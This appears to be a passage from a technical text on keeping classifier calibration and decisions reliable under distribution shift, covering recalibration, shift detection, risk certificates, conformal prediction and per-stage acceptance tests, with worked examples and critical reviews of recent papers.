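Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) prove a result with the same structure for a stream of unlabelled data in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*. Their algorithm keeps updating its estimate of the class proportions and adjusts a pretrained classifier to match. They split its error into one term that vanishes over time and one that depends on the quality of calibration.

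Jeong and colleagues calibrate a second classifier, which they use only to estimate the class proportions. They keep it separate because the main classifier may be of a type that cannot represent the true probabilities, such as a linear model when the true boundary is curved. Dividing the second classifier's scores into finer groups preserves more information about the class but leaves fewer labelled examples in each group, which makes the estimated class frequencies less reliable. Their calibration strategy aims to balance the lost information against this estimation error. The approach still assumes label shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

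### Recalibrating on late labels

Labels allow a direct correction, and the simplest schedule refits the calibration map after every stage. The new map describes the stage that has just ended, so it helps only if errors persist. Suppose the confidence gap $g_t$ varies around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and successive gaps have correlation $\rho$. If the operator subtracts the last gap from the next stage's confidence, the remaining gap is $g_t - g_{t-1}$, and its mean square is

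$$E\bigl[(g_t - g_{t-1})^2\bigr] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

This is smaller than the original $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above one half. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap falls from 0.05 to 0.022. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 0.059. Subtracting only the fraction $\rho$ of the last gap is safer, because it never increases the mean square gap. If the average gap is not zero, as with a classifier that is always overconfident, correcting is worthwhile at lower correlations too. When labels take longer to arrive, the relevant correlation is between stages that are further apart, and it will usually be lower.

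Online recalibration updates the map after every label instead. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, do this for two-class problems with *Platt scaling*, which has two parameters:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

This is temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/a$ when $b = 0$, and the label-shift formula when $a = 1$. After each outcome, the algorithm adjusts $a$ and $b$ to reduce the log loss.

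Gupta and Ramdas tested it on artificial data with one input $x$, whose average rises from 0 to 24 over 6,000 cases. The probability of the positive class alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units of $x$. This relationship stays fixed as the distribution of $x$ changes, so the shift is covariate shift. They trained a classifier on the first 1,000 cases and then froze it. Calibration error in the table is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

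| Cases | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, online | Calibration error, frozen | Calibration error, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501–2,000 | 81.2% | 81.7% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43.1% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5,501–6,000 | 23.6% | 87.8% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

In the last period, the frozen classifier's predictions were nearly the reverse of the truth. The algorithm made $a$ negative, which swaps the two classes, and reached an accuracy close to the maximum of 90%. In the middle period, the classifier's scores contained little usable information, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ could repair them. A new classifier could have helped, because $x$ still determined the probabilities.

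The theoretical guarantee concerns *regret*, which is the algorithm's total log loss minus that of the best fixed pair $(a, b)$ in hindsight. For scores between 0.01 and 0.99, Gupta and Ramdas prove that

$$\text{regret} \le 2\,(e^B + 10B)\log T + 1$$

after $T$ cases, where $B$ limits the size of the parameters through $a^2 + b^2 \le B^2$. The bound holds for every possible sequence of inputs and outcomes. With $B = 2$, the average extra loss is at most 0.05 per case after 10,000 cases and 0.006 after 100,000.

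A small regret does not imply good calibration, because the best fixed pair may be poorly calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a step called *calibeating*. Its simplest form replaces each new forecast with the share of positives among earlier cases whose forecasts fell in the same bin. If 85% of earlier cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the next forecast in that bin becomes 0.85. A more elaborate form randomizes between neighbouring bins, which gives guarantees even for outcomes chosen to defeat the forecaster.

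These methods receive each outcome before they make the next prediction. In a clinic where labels take three months to arrive, the most recent labeled case would be three months old, so the guarantees would not apply as stated.

### What theory guarantees when the environment changes

Guarantees for outcomes chosen by an adversary are cautious, since most deployments change only now and then. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, design forecasters whose calibration improves automatically when the environment is more stable. In each round, the forecaster predicts the probability of an event and then learns whether it happened. The total error after $T$ rounds is

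$$\text{Cal}_1 = \sum_p n(p)\,\bigl|\bar{y}(p) - p\bigr|,$$

where $n(p)$ is the number of times the forecaster predicted $p$ and $\bar{y}(p)$ is the share of those rounds in which the event happened. Dividing by $T$ gives the calibration error per prediction, which works like ECE with a separate bin for every distinct forecast.

Suppose the true probability is constant within each of $W$ segments and changes between them. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Liu and colleagues guarantee a total error of at most $\sqrt{WT}$ over $T$ rounds, or $\sqrt{W/T}$ per prediction. With 10,000 rounds, the bound per prediction is 0.01 for one segment and 0.02 for four. The forecaster does not need to know how many segments there are or when they begin. The best explicit algorithms for arbitrary outcomes guarantee a total error of at most $T^{2/3}$, or about 0.046 per prediction for the same number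 of rounds.

A second bound covers changes that are brief or small. Let $C$ be the sum over all rounds of the distance between the true probability and its median. The total error is at most about $\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3}$. If the probability is 0.10 except for 100 rounds at 0.60, then $C = 50$ and the error per prediction is at most about 0.018, no matter when those 100 rounds occur. The algorithm achieves the smaller of the two bounds.

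These guarantees cover the whole sequence and do not imply calibration stability. For example, if a forecaster always predicts 0.7 and the event happens in 60% of rounds in the first half and 80% in the second, its calibration error is zero over the whole sequence but 0.10 in each half.

The forecasters also ignore all inputs, so even a well-calibrated one would not help a doctor decide whom to treat. Gupta and Ramdas raise this objection and therefore start from a trained classifier. Liu and colleagues describe parallel work by Huang and others that extends a similar guarantee to predictions that use inputs.

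### Nine years of loan defaults

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare update policies on a real sequence of 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, 20% of which ended in default. A model built from many small decision trees predicts the probability of default from ten variables, such as income, credit score and the purpose of the loan. It is trained on the loans issued before 2010, and each year from 2010 to 2018 is a stage.

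For each year, Rahman and Tabassum compute the AUROC, $A_t$, and the ECE of the predicted default probabilities, $C_t$. Their measure of stability is the *volatility*

$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(|A_t - A_{t-1}| + |C_t - C_{t-1}|\bigr).$$

Volatility counts improvements and deteriorations equally. If AUROC is constant, a model whose ECE is 0.08 every year has zero volatility, while one whose ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and stays there has nonzero volatility.

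The paper compares four policies: leaving the model alone, recalibrating it every year, retraining it every year on the previous three years of data, and a *triggered* policy that acts only when the inputs have changed enough. If the change is moderate, the triggered policy recalibrates the model only if ECE is also high. If the change is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if ECE or AUROC is poor. The table also includes a second triggered policy with different thresholds.

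| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Mean Brier score | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| Triggered, steadier | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 |
| Triggered, cheaper | 0.641 | 0.026 | 0.142 | 0.035 |

Yearly recalibration reduced mean ECE by about a quarter but raised volatility by about a third. Isotonic regression, the method used, fits any non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities, so it hardly affected the ranking of borrowers. The extra volatility must therefore have come mainly from changes in ECE. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that such a flexible map overreacts to noise in a single year of data. But with an average of roughly 150,000 loans a year, the standard error of a 20% default rate is only 0.001. Unless some years had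 far fewer loans, the one-year lag seems a more likely cause, because if defaults rise one year and fall the next, a correction based on the previous year is wrong both times.

Volatility is a poor target on its own. Of the two triggered policies, the steadier one had lower volatility (0.029 compared with 0.035) but a higher mean ECE (0.032 compared with 0.026). Both retrained the model once, but the steadier policy recalibrated it twice and the other only once. Rahman and Tabassum also report downside volatility, which counts only the years they class as a deterioration, and it was 0.017 for both policies. The other policy's higher overall volatility therefore came from years that they did not class as a deterioration, and some of it may have been ECE falling.

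Yearly retraining had the best AUROC, ECE, Brier score and downside volatility, but its disadvantage is cost. Rahman and Tabassum count each retraining as 5 cost units and each recalibration as 1, so yearly retraining totals 45 units over nine years. They report 12 units for the steadier triggered policy, but its one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7. The other 5 may be for initial training, although they don't count this for the policy without updates, which also needs it. Both 7 and 12 are far below the 45 units for yearly retraining.

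There is only weak evidence that triggered updates are steadier than yearly retraining. The volatilities differ by only 0.002, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years they used for the comparison. A fair test would use earlier years to choose the thresholds and later years to make the comparison.

Their confidence intervals do not resolve this. They computed the intervals by repeatedly drawing nine years at random with replacement and recalculating volatility each time. But volatility depends on the order of the years, and random draws put distant years side by side. If ECE rose evenly from 0.01 to 0.09 over nine years, consecutive years would differ by 0.01, while two randomly drawn years would differ by 0.03 on average. The method therefore overstates volatility when change is gradual. For the policy without updates, the interval runs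 from 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes the policy's measured volatility of 0.032.

The study also assumes that every outcome is known at the end of the year in which the lender issued the loan. In practice, many borrowers default later. If only half of the eventual defaults had appeared by the end of that year, recalibrating to the known outcomes would lower a correct prediction of 20% to 10%. All the results come from one dataset of approved loans, so the same policies may perform differently in other settings.

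### Choosing between leaving, recalibrating and retraining

The operator should first compute the accuracy, the signed confidence gap and the error in each bin, with their standard errors, on the most recent labelled cases. Comparing these results with those of a newly trained classifier on the same cases then helps to show whether the deployed classifier is outdated or the inputs have become harder.

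| Recent labelled cases | Option to try first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is acceptable, and calibration errors are within the noise | Leave the classifier alone |
| Ranking is as good as before, but the probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme | Recalibrate with one or two parameters |
| A newly trained classifier is clearly more accurate | Retrain, then recalibrate on recent cases that were not part of the training |
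| Accuracy has fallen, and a new classifier does no better | Recalibrate, and defer more cases |

A replay of past stages can then test the chosen option before it affects any decisions:

1. For each past stage, fit the update using only the labels that had arrived before that stage began. If labels take three months, an update for June can use predictions made up to the end of February.
2. Apply the updated and the existing classifier to that stage, and compute the Brier score, accuracy and signed gap of both.
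3. Compare the results over several stages. Adopt the update only if it lowers the Brier score by more than the noise and does not produce a much larger gap in any one stage.
4. If recalibration overshoots from stage to stage, apply only part of the correction or fit it to several stages at once.

The replay includes the label delay, so it will show errors that change too quickly for recalibration to correct. It should also include any rule that triggers updates, and the rule's thresholds should be chosen on earlier stages than the ones used to evaluate them.

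If labels don't arrive routinely, labelling a small sample is usually more useful than an elaborate adaptation method. With 400 randomly chosen cases and an accuracy near 0.80, a gap of 0.06 between average confidence and accuracy is about three standard errors from zero. If labelling a sample is impossible, correcting for label shift is reasonable when outside evidence, such as public figures on an outbreak, shows that only the class proportions have changed. Entropy minimization is riskier, and an operator who uses it should run a frozen copy of the classifier alongside the adapted one. If their predictions begin to differ on many cases, or the adapted copy assigns most inputs to a few classes, the operator can return to the frozen copy while checking which is right.

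Results recorded before and after an update come from different versions of the classifier, so the operator should run both versions on the same inputs before comparing stages. The operator should also refit alarm limits and any formula that estimates accuracy from confidence. If earlier conditions are likely to return, as with winter pneumonia, the operator should test the new version on labelled cases from those conditions and keep the old version available.

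## Testing whether decisions stay reliable

Some systems act on predictions above a confidence threshold and defer the rest to a person. The error rate among the cases such a system handles alone can rise fivefold even if its average confidence and overall accuracy stay the same.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs 10 units, acting on a correct one costs nothing, and deferring a case to a radiologist costs 1. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected cost of acting on it is $10(1-p)$. Acting is cheaper than deferring when

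$$10(1-p) < 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

For other costs, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of deferral divided by the cost of an error.

This calculation assumes that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist is wrong in 5% of deferred cases, deferral costs $1 + 10 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ and the threshold falls to 0.85. Errors may also differ in cost. If a missed pneumonia costs 50 and an unnecessary treatment costs 5, the system should act on "no pneumonia" only above 0.98 but on "pneumonia" above 0.80. Confidence then has to be calibrated separately for each predicted class.

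### The same averages with worse decisions

In this invented example, the system automates cases with confidence above 0.9 and defers the rest. In both stages, half of the cases have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.65, so the system automates half the cases in each stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at confidence 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
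| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error rate among automated cases | 5% | 25% |
| Cost per case | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Cost per case if everything is deferred | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The costs per case are

$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.75.$$

In stage 1, using the classifier costs 25% less than sending every case to a radiologist. In stage 2, using it costs 75% more than not using it. New diagnostic criteria could cause this change even if the images stayed the same.

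In this example, confidence drift is zero and the confidence gap is zero in both stages, so a penalty on either would also be zero. But ECE rises from 0 to 0.20.

A confidence gap can also appear without affecting any decision. If accuracy at confidence 0.65 had fallen to 0.45 and accuracy at confidence 0.95 had not changed, the classifier would have become overconfident by 0.10 on average. The cost would still be 0.75, because the system defers all the affected cases.

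### What would be enough

Acting only when confidence is above 0.9 has the lowest expected loss of any rule based on confidence alone if accuracy is at least 0.9 at every confidence level above 0.9 and at most 0.9 at every level below it. Calibration at every confidence level would ensure this. So would an accuracy of 0.9 at a confidence of 0.9, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Stage 2 of the example doesn't meet that condition, because accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.75 as confidence rises.

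The condition has to hold in every stage. If several departments use the same classifier with different costs, it also has to hold at every threshold. An operator who also wants to predict the number of errors needs the classifier's average confidence on the automated cases to match its accuracy on them.

Low ECE limits how much a bad decision rule can cost. Suppose the threshold lies on the edge of a bin, and the predictions in a bin above it have average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ but accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ below 0.9. Acting on them costs more than deferring them by

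$$10(1-\text{acc}_b) - 1 = 10(0.9-\text{acc}_b) \le 10(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b).$$

The same argument applies to bins below the threshold where the system should have acted. Averaged over all bins, the avoidable cost per case is therefore at most 10 times the ECE. An ECE of 0.01 in every stage would limit it to at most 0.10. In stage 2, the avoidable cost is 0.75, below the limit of 2.00.

Average confidence can change while these conditions hold. Suppose predictions at 0.95 and 0.65 stay calibrated, but the share of cases at 0.95 falls from 50% to 20%. Average confidence then falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The error rate among automated cases stays at 5%, and the cost rises only to 0.90, because more cases need a radiologist. To keep the average at 0.80, the classifier would have to overstate its confidence in some cases.

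A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. If a classifier ignored its input, reported a confidence of 0.80 on every case and was right 80% of the time, the system would defer every case at a cost of 1.00. The classifier in stage 1 has the same overall accuracy but a cost of only 0.75, because it separates the predictions that are likely to be wrong from the rest.

This ability to rank errors determines how many cases the system can automate at an acceptable error rate. The usual test is *selective prediction*, in which the system acts only on its most confident predictions. *Coverage* is the share of cases it acts on, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. In stage 1, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% lowers the error rate from 20% to 5%. In stage 2, the same reduction raises it from 20% to 25%.

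### Confident errors in satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested selective prediction on satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, so that differences in calibration would come from the encoders.

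The selective prediction tests used four datasets, each with 10 to 45 classes, such as types of land use. The researchers added three kinds of damage to the test images (cloud with shadows, sensor noise and motion blur), each at five levels.

On clean images, the satellite and photograph encoders had almost the same accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). At the third level of cloud, ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the photograph encoders. Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident. Low ECE on clean images was little help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones, since the encoders' ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images had a correlation of only 0.07.

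The researchers first measured how much deferring the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy on the rest. As the damage increased, this gain fell to about zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. Even if every deferred prediction is wrong, deferring 10% of cases can raise accuracy by at most 9 points when it starts at 0.84, and by less than 2 points when it starts at 0.15.

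Their second measure is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, taken over all coverages, minus the area for a perfect ranking with the same accuracy. A perfect ranking scores zero, and a random ranking scores about $-a\log a$ for a classifier with accuracy $a$. The last column uses the random-ranking score as a rough comparison.

| Images | Mean accuracy | Excess area | Excess area for a random ranking |
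|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The measured area is about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at level 3 and 70% at level 5. Confidence therefore still seems to rank errors somewhat better than chance under heavy cloud, but much worse than on clean images.

To study confident errors, the researchers counted test images that met three conditions: the damage had moved the image's features by more than the median distance, the classifier's confidence was above 0.9, and its prediction was wrong. On average, 9.9% of test images met all three, with about 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the photograph encoders. The total share of confident errors could be higher because this count excludes images whose features moved less.

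A system that acts automatically when confidence is above 0.9 would act on all of these errors. With the costs used earlier, these errors alone would cost 0.99 per case, almost as much as deferring everything. Raising the threshold would defer some of them, but also correct predictions with similar confidence.

The usual corrections did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE at cloud level 3, leaving it at 0.403. Averaging five classifiers improved calibration somewhat at that level but worsened it for one encoder at level 5. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

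Damage changed the features of the satellite encoders less than those of the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause, since the linear classifier's inputs then contained little evidence of the damage. This is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, also had stable features but made the fewest confident errors. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, not just in pretraining.

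The results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that shift cannot be detected from the model's own confidence. If the classifiers were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell from at least 0.80 on clean images to about two thirds at level 3 of cloud. An operator could have noticed that fall, but confidence would still have been a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The damage was also artificial. At the highest level, cloud covered the whole image, so no classifier could recover much information and the right response would be low confidence on every image.

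### Detecting harmful shift without labels

Many detectors raise an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes, whether or not its decisions get worse. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests one such detector on classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The detector computes the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*, which is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample. Leong runs the detector on 50 streams without shift and sets the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of the streams' highest KS values.

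The main experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The detector raised an alarm in every run. In 694 of them, or 86.8%, the alarm came after the shift began and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

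Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless, so even a classifier that recognized every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Harmless variation can also cause alarms. When ordinary prompts came from five kinds of source instead of one, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

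Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect only shifts that increase error. They train a second model on labelled data to estimate the first model's error on each input. The estimates need not be accurate, as long as they separate most large errors from small ones. They choose the cut-off for the estimates that catches the most large errors while keeping false discoveries to at most 20% of the cases above it.

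Suppose a classifier is wrong in 14% of labelled cases. The second model flags 12% of all cases, made up of 10% where the classifier is wrong and 2% where it is correct. Later, the second model flags 30% of all cases. If flagged but correct cases still make up at most 2% of the total, the classifier must be wrong in at least 28%. Because 28% is well above 14%, the test raises an alarm once enough cases have arrived to rule out sampling error.

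The calculation assumes that, averaged over the deployment so far, the share of all cases that are flagged but correct has not risen above its original value. Amoukou and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the test runs. The guarantee does not cover missed shifts, such as concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

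The assumption can fail even if the second model remains as precise as before. If the flagged share rose to 30% and five in six flagged predictions were still wrong, 5% of all cases would be flagged but correct, up from 2%. In the researchers' experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, although most violations were smaller than one percentage point.

They created more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets by withholding parts of the training data and reintroducing them later. The test detected 83% of the shifts that an equivalent test with true labels would have flagged as harmful, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test based on the average estimated error detected 67% of them, and 41% of its alarms were false.

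The test was more conservative on natural shifts in US census data. The researchers trained a classifier on each state's 2014 data to predict income, then applied it to other states and later years. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An operator can therefore take an alarm seriously, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that decisions are still reliable.

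The method accepts any bounded measure of error. If a system acts automatically on predictions with confidence above 0.9, the operator could count only the wrong predictions above that threshold. This would match the measure to the decision, but the second model would still need to detect confident errors from the inputs alone.

### Random audits that trigger action

Labels from a small random sample allow a stronger check. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use these labels to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate, called a *risk certificate*. The operator sets a maximum acceptable error rate. While the certificate is below this maximum, the system may keep predicting and make corrections that need few resources, such as recalibration. When the certificate exceeds the maximum, the system hands cases to a person and schedules a return to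 an earlier version or a full retraining.

For an audit of $n$ cases at step $t$, the certificate adds a margin to the observed error rate:

$$U_t = \hat{R}_t + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any certificate is ever too low. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true average. It then divides $\delta$ among all sample sizes and all steps, so that the total chance of failure never exceeds $\delta$. The operator can therefore look at each result before deciding whether to buy more labels. The cases must be a random sample of the recent window, so labels from patients who happened to return to hospital would not qualify.

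This flexibility requires many labels. With $\delta = 0.05$, an audit of 100 cases at the first step has a margin of 0.26, so even with no errors it could not certify an error rate below 0.20, the limit in the experiments. Certifying that rate would take about 180 error-free cases at step 1 and about 370 at step 1,000.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested six responses to drift on several streams, with labels arriving 50 steps late. The table covers Camelyon17, whose tissue images arrive one hospital at a time, and DomainNet, whose images arrive one visual style at a time. A violation is a step at which the error rate among the system's predictions exceeded 0.20. The cost includes labels, computing and handovers, in units the researchers chose.

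| Response | Camelyon17: violations | Steps to recover | Cost | DomainNet: violations | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 | 63 | 260 | 4.1 |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 | 6 | 110 | 64.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 96 | 41.5 | 14 | 132 | 45.0 |
| Deferral based on uncertainty only | 14 | 160 | 9.8 | 27 | 205 | 12.4 |
| Controller without certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 | 11 | 141 | 22.5 |
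| Controller with certificate | 0 | 62 | 24.6 | 1 | 88 | 29.8 |

Adding the certificate removed nearly all violations and raised costs by about a third, but the reported costs are hard to reconcile with the formula. At 0.05 units per label, a total cost of 24.6 would cover fewer than 500 labels over the whole Camelyon17 stream, even if labels were the only cost. With an observed error rate of 5%, a single certificate at step 100 would need more labels than that to get below 0.20. The experiments may have used a tighter limit than the published one.

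Because of the label delay, the certificate also describes a window that ended 50 steps ago, so it responds late to an abrupt change.

The choice of which error rate to certify also matters. In the two-stage example, overall error stays at 20%, while selective risk, the error rate among automated cases, rises from 5% to 25%. A certificate for selective risk would therefore distinguish the stages, but one for overall error would not. Lamaakal and colleagues extend their method to selective risk and also require a minimum coverage, so that a system cannot meet the limit by deferring almost everything.

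### Prediction sets under drift

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single prediction with a set of classes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version scores each labelled example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, then picks a cut-off that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new case, each class is scored as 1 minus its predicted probability, and the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The system can act if the set contains exactly one class and defer otherwise.

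If the new cases and the labelled examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average. Automated decisions can be right less often than that. Suppose there are two classes, and the system automates the 60% of cases where the set contains only one. The other 40% of sets contain both classes, so they never miss the true one. If 10% of all sets miss, all of those misses are in the automated cases, and one sixth of the automated decisions are wrong.

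Drift breaks the exchangeability assumption. One response, adaptive conformal inference, changes the cut-off $q_t$ after each label:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - 0.1),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, a miss raises the cut-off by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. One miss for every nine hits therefore leaves it unchanged. With suitable step sizes, the long-run share of sets that contain the truth approaches 90% for any sequence of data.

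Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, object that a long-run average of coverage does not ensure that prediction sets are reliable at any particular time or that they are informative. For example, a method could be right 90% of the time without using the inputs, by listing every class for nine cases out of ten and none for the tenth. Sets that contain the truth 100% of the time in one stage and 80% in the next would also average 90%.

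Liang and colleagues instead measure how far the probability of coverage, given the data so far, is from 90% at each step, and add up these distances. For those two stages the average distance is 10 percentage points, even though the average coverage is 90%. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, tests for drift and updates the set of past examples it uses to calculate the cut-off. They prove that its total distance is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee, whether the distribution changes abruptly or smoothly. The proof assumes that cases are independent and that a label arrives after every prediction. The guarantee applies to all prediction sets together, so it does not limit the error rate among single-class sets.

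Importance weighting of the old examples restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct, but Leong's tests show how easily the weights can fail. After an alarm, his system trained a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones and used its output to set the weights, which were limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new inputs were so easy to separate that every weight fell to 0.1. Weighting all the old examples equally doesn't change their relative influence, so the correction did almost nothing.

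When the new data were paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard 3's prediction sets that contained the true class fell from 89% to about 18%, and weighting raised it to only 19%. For a smaller classifier based on DeBERTa, whose weights did not collapse as Llama Guard 3's did, the share fell from 91% to 40%, and weighting raised it back to 79%.

Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights worked much better on a collection of real attempts to bypass safety rules, raising coverage from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3. Leong did not repeat this test on the other shifts. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift and the guarantee did not apply. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both classes, so some of the gain may come from cases that the system would defer.

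### The practical case for steady confidence

One reason to keep confidence steady is that organizations set fixed thresholds, then hire reviewers and plan workloads around the number of cases that cross them. If confidence falls suddenly, a classifier may defer twice as many X-rays as a hospital's radiologists can read that day. The delays can harm patients even if the lower confidence is correct.

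However, steady average confidence does not fix the number of deferred cases. In a two-class problem, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. If the average is 0.80 and the threshold 0.9, every case could have a confidence of 0.80, and the system would defer them all. At the other extreme, nearly 75% of cases could be just above 0.9 and the rest at 0.5:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80.$$

A department with 1,000 X-rays a day could therefore have from about 250 to 1,000 cases to review, with no change in average confidence. To plan staffing, it should track the share of cases below the threshold, which is as easy to compute as average confidence and also needs no labels.

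The department could keep the workload constant by always deferring the least confident half of its cases, but the error rate would then vary instead. In the earlier calibrated example, where only 20% of cases have a confidence of 0.95, the system would have to automate another 30% at 0.65. Its error rate on automated cases would be 23%, and the cost would be 1.65 per case instead of 0.90.

If review capacity is limited, the cost of deferral should reflect that. For example, if overtime raises the cost of a review from 1 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the system automates more cases. The classifier's confidence doesn't need to change.

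### An acceptance test for each stage

The operator can combine these checks into a test that every stage must pass. The numbers below are based on the same costs as before, so automation is cheaper than deferral only if the error rate among automated cases is below 10%.

1. Before deployment, write down the costs, the threshold, the review capacity and the sample size. Changing them after seeing the results would make the test easier to pass.
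2. In each stage, draw 400 automated cases at random and have someone label them. Accept the error rate if at most 29 predictions are wrong. A system with an error rate of 10% or more has less than a 4% chance of passing.
3. Check the cases near the threshold separately. If predictions between 0.90 and 0.95 are clearly right less than 90% of the time, raise the threshold or recalibrate. If predictions between 0.85 and 0.90 are clearly right more often than that, the system is deferring too many cases.
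4. Compare the number of deferred cases with the review capacity. This needs no labels, so the operator can do it every day.
5. Estimate the total cost per case and compare it with the cost of deferring everything.

The sample size in step 2 accounts for repeated testing. A system with a true error rate of 5% has a 98% chance of passing one stage and about a 79% chance of passing all twelve monthly stages in a year. With 200 labels and a limit of 12 errors, it would pass a single stage only 80% of the time and all twelve 6% of the time. In the two-stage example, the audit would find about 20 errors in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2.

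Step 3 is necessary because an acceptable average can hide a group of bad decisions. Suppose half of the automated cases are right 99% of the time, while the other half have confidences just above 0.9 and are right only 85% of the time. The overall error rate is 8%, but acting on a case in the second half has an average loss of 1.5, compared with 1 for deferring it. If losses differ by class, or if some groups of patients could be affected differently, each class or group needs its own sample.

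The operator should judge each stage separately, because good results in one stage do not undo errors in another. If a stage fails, the system should defer all its cases until an update passes a replay on recent labelled data. A stage cannot pass until its labels arrive. The operator should audit every stage even if a label-free detector raises no alarm, though an alarm is a reason to audit early.
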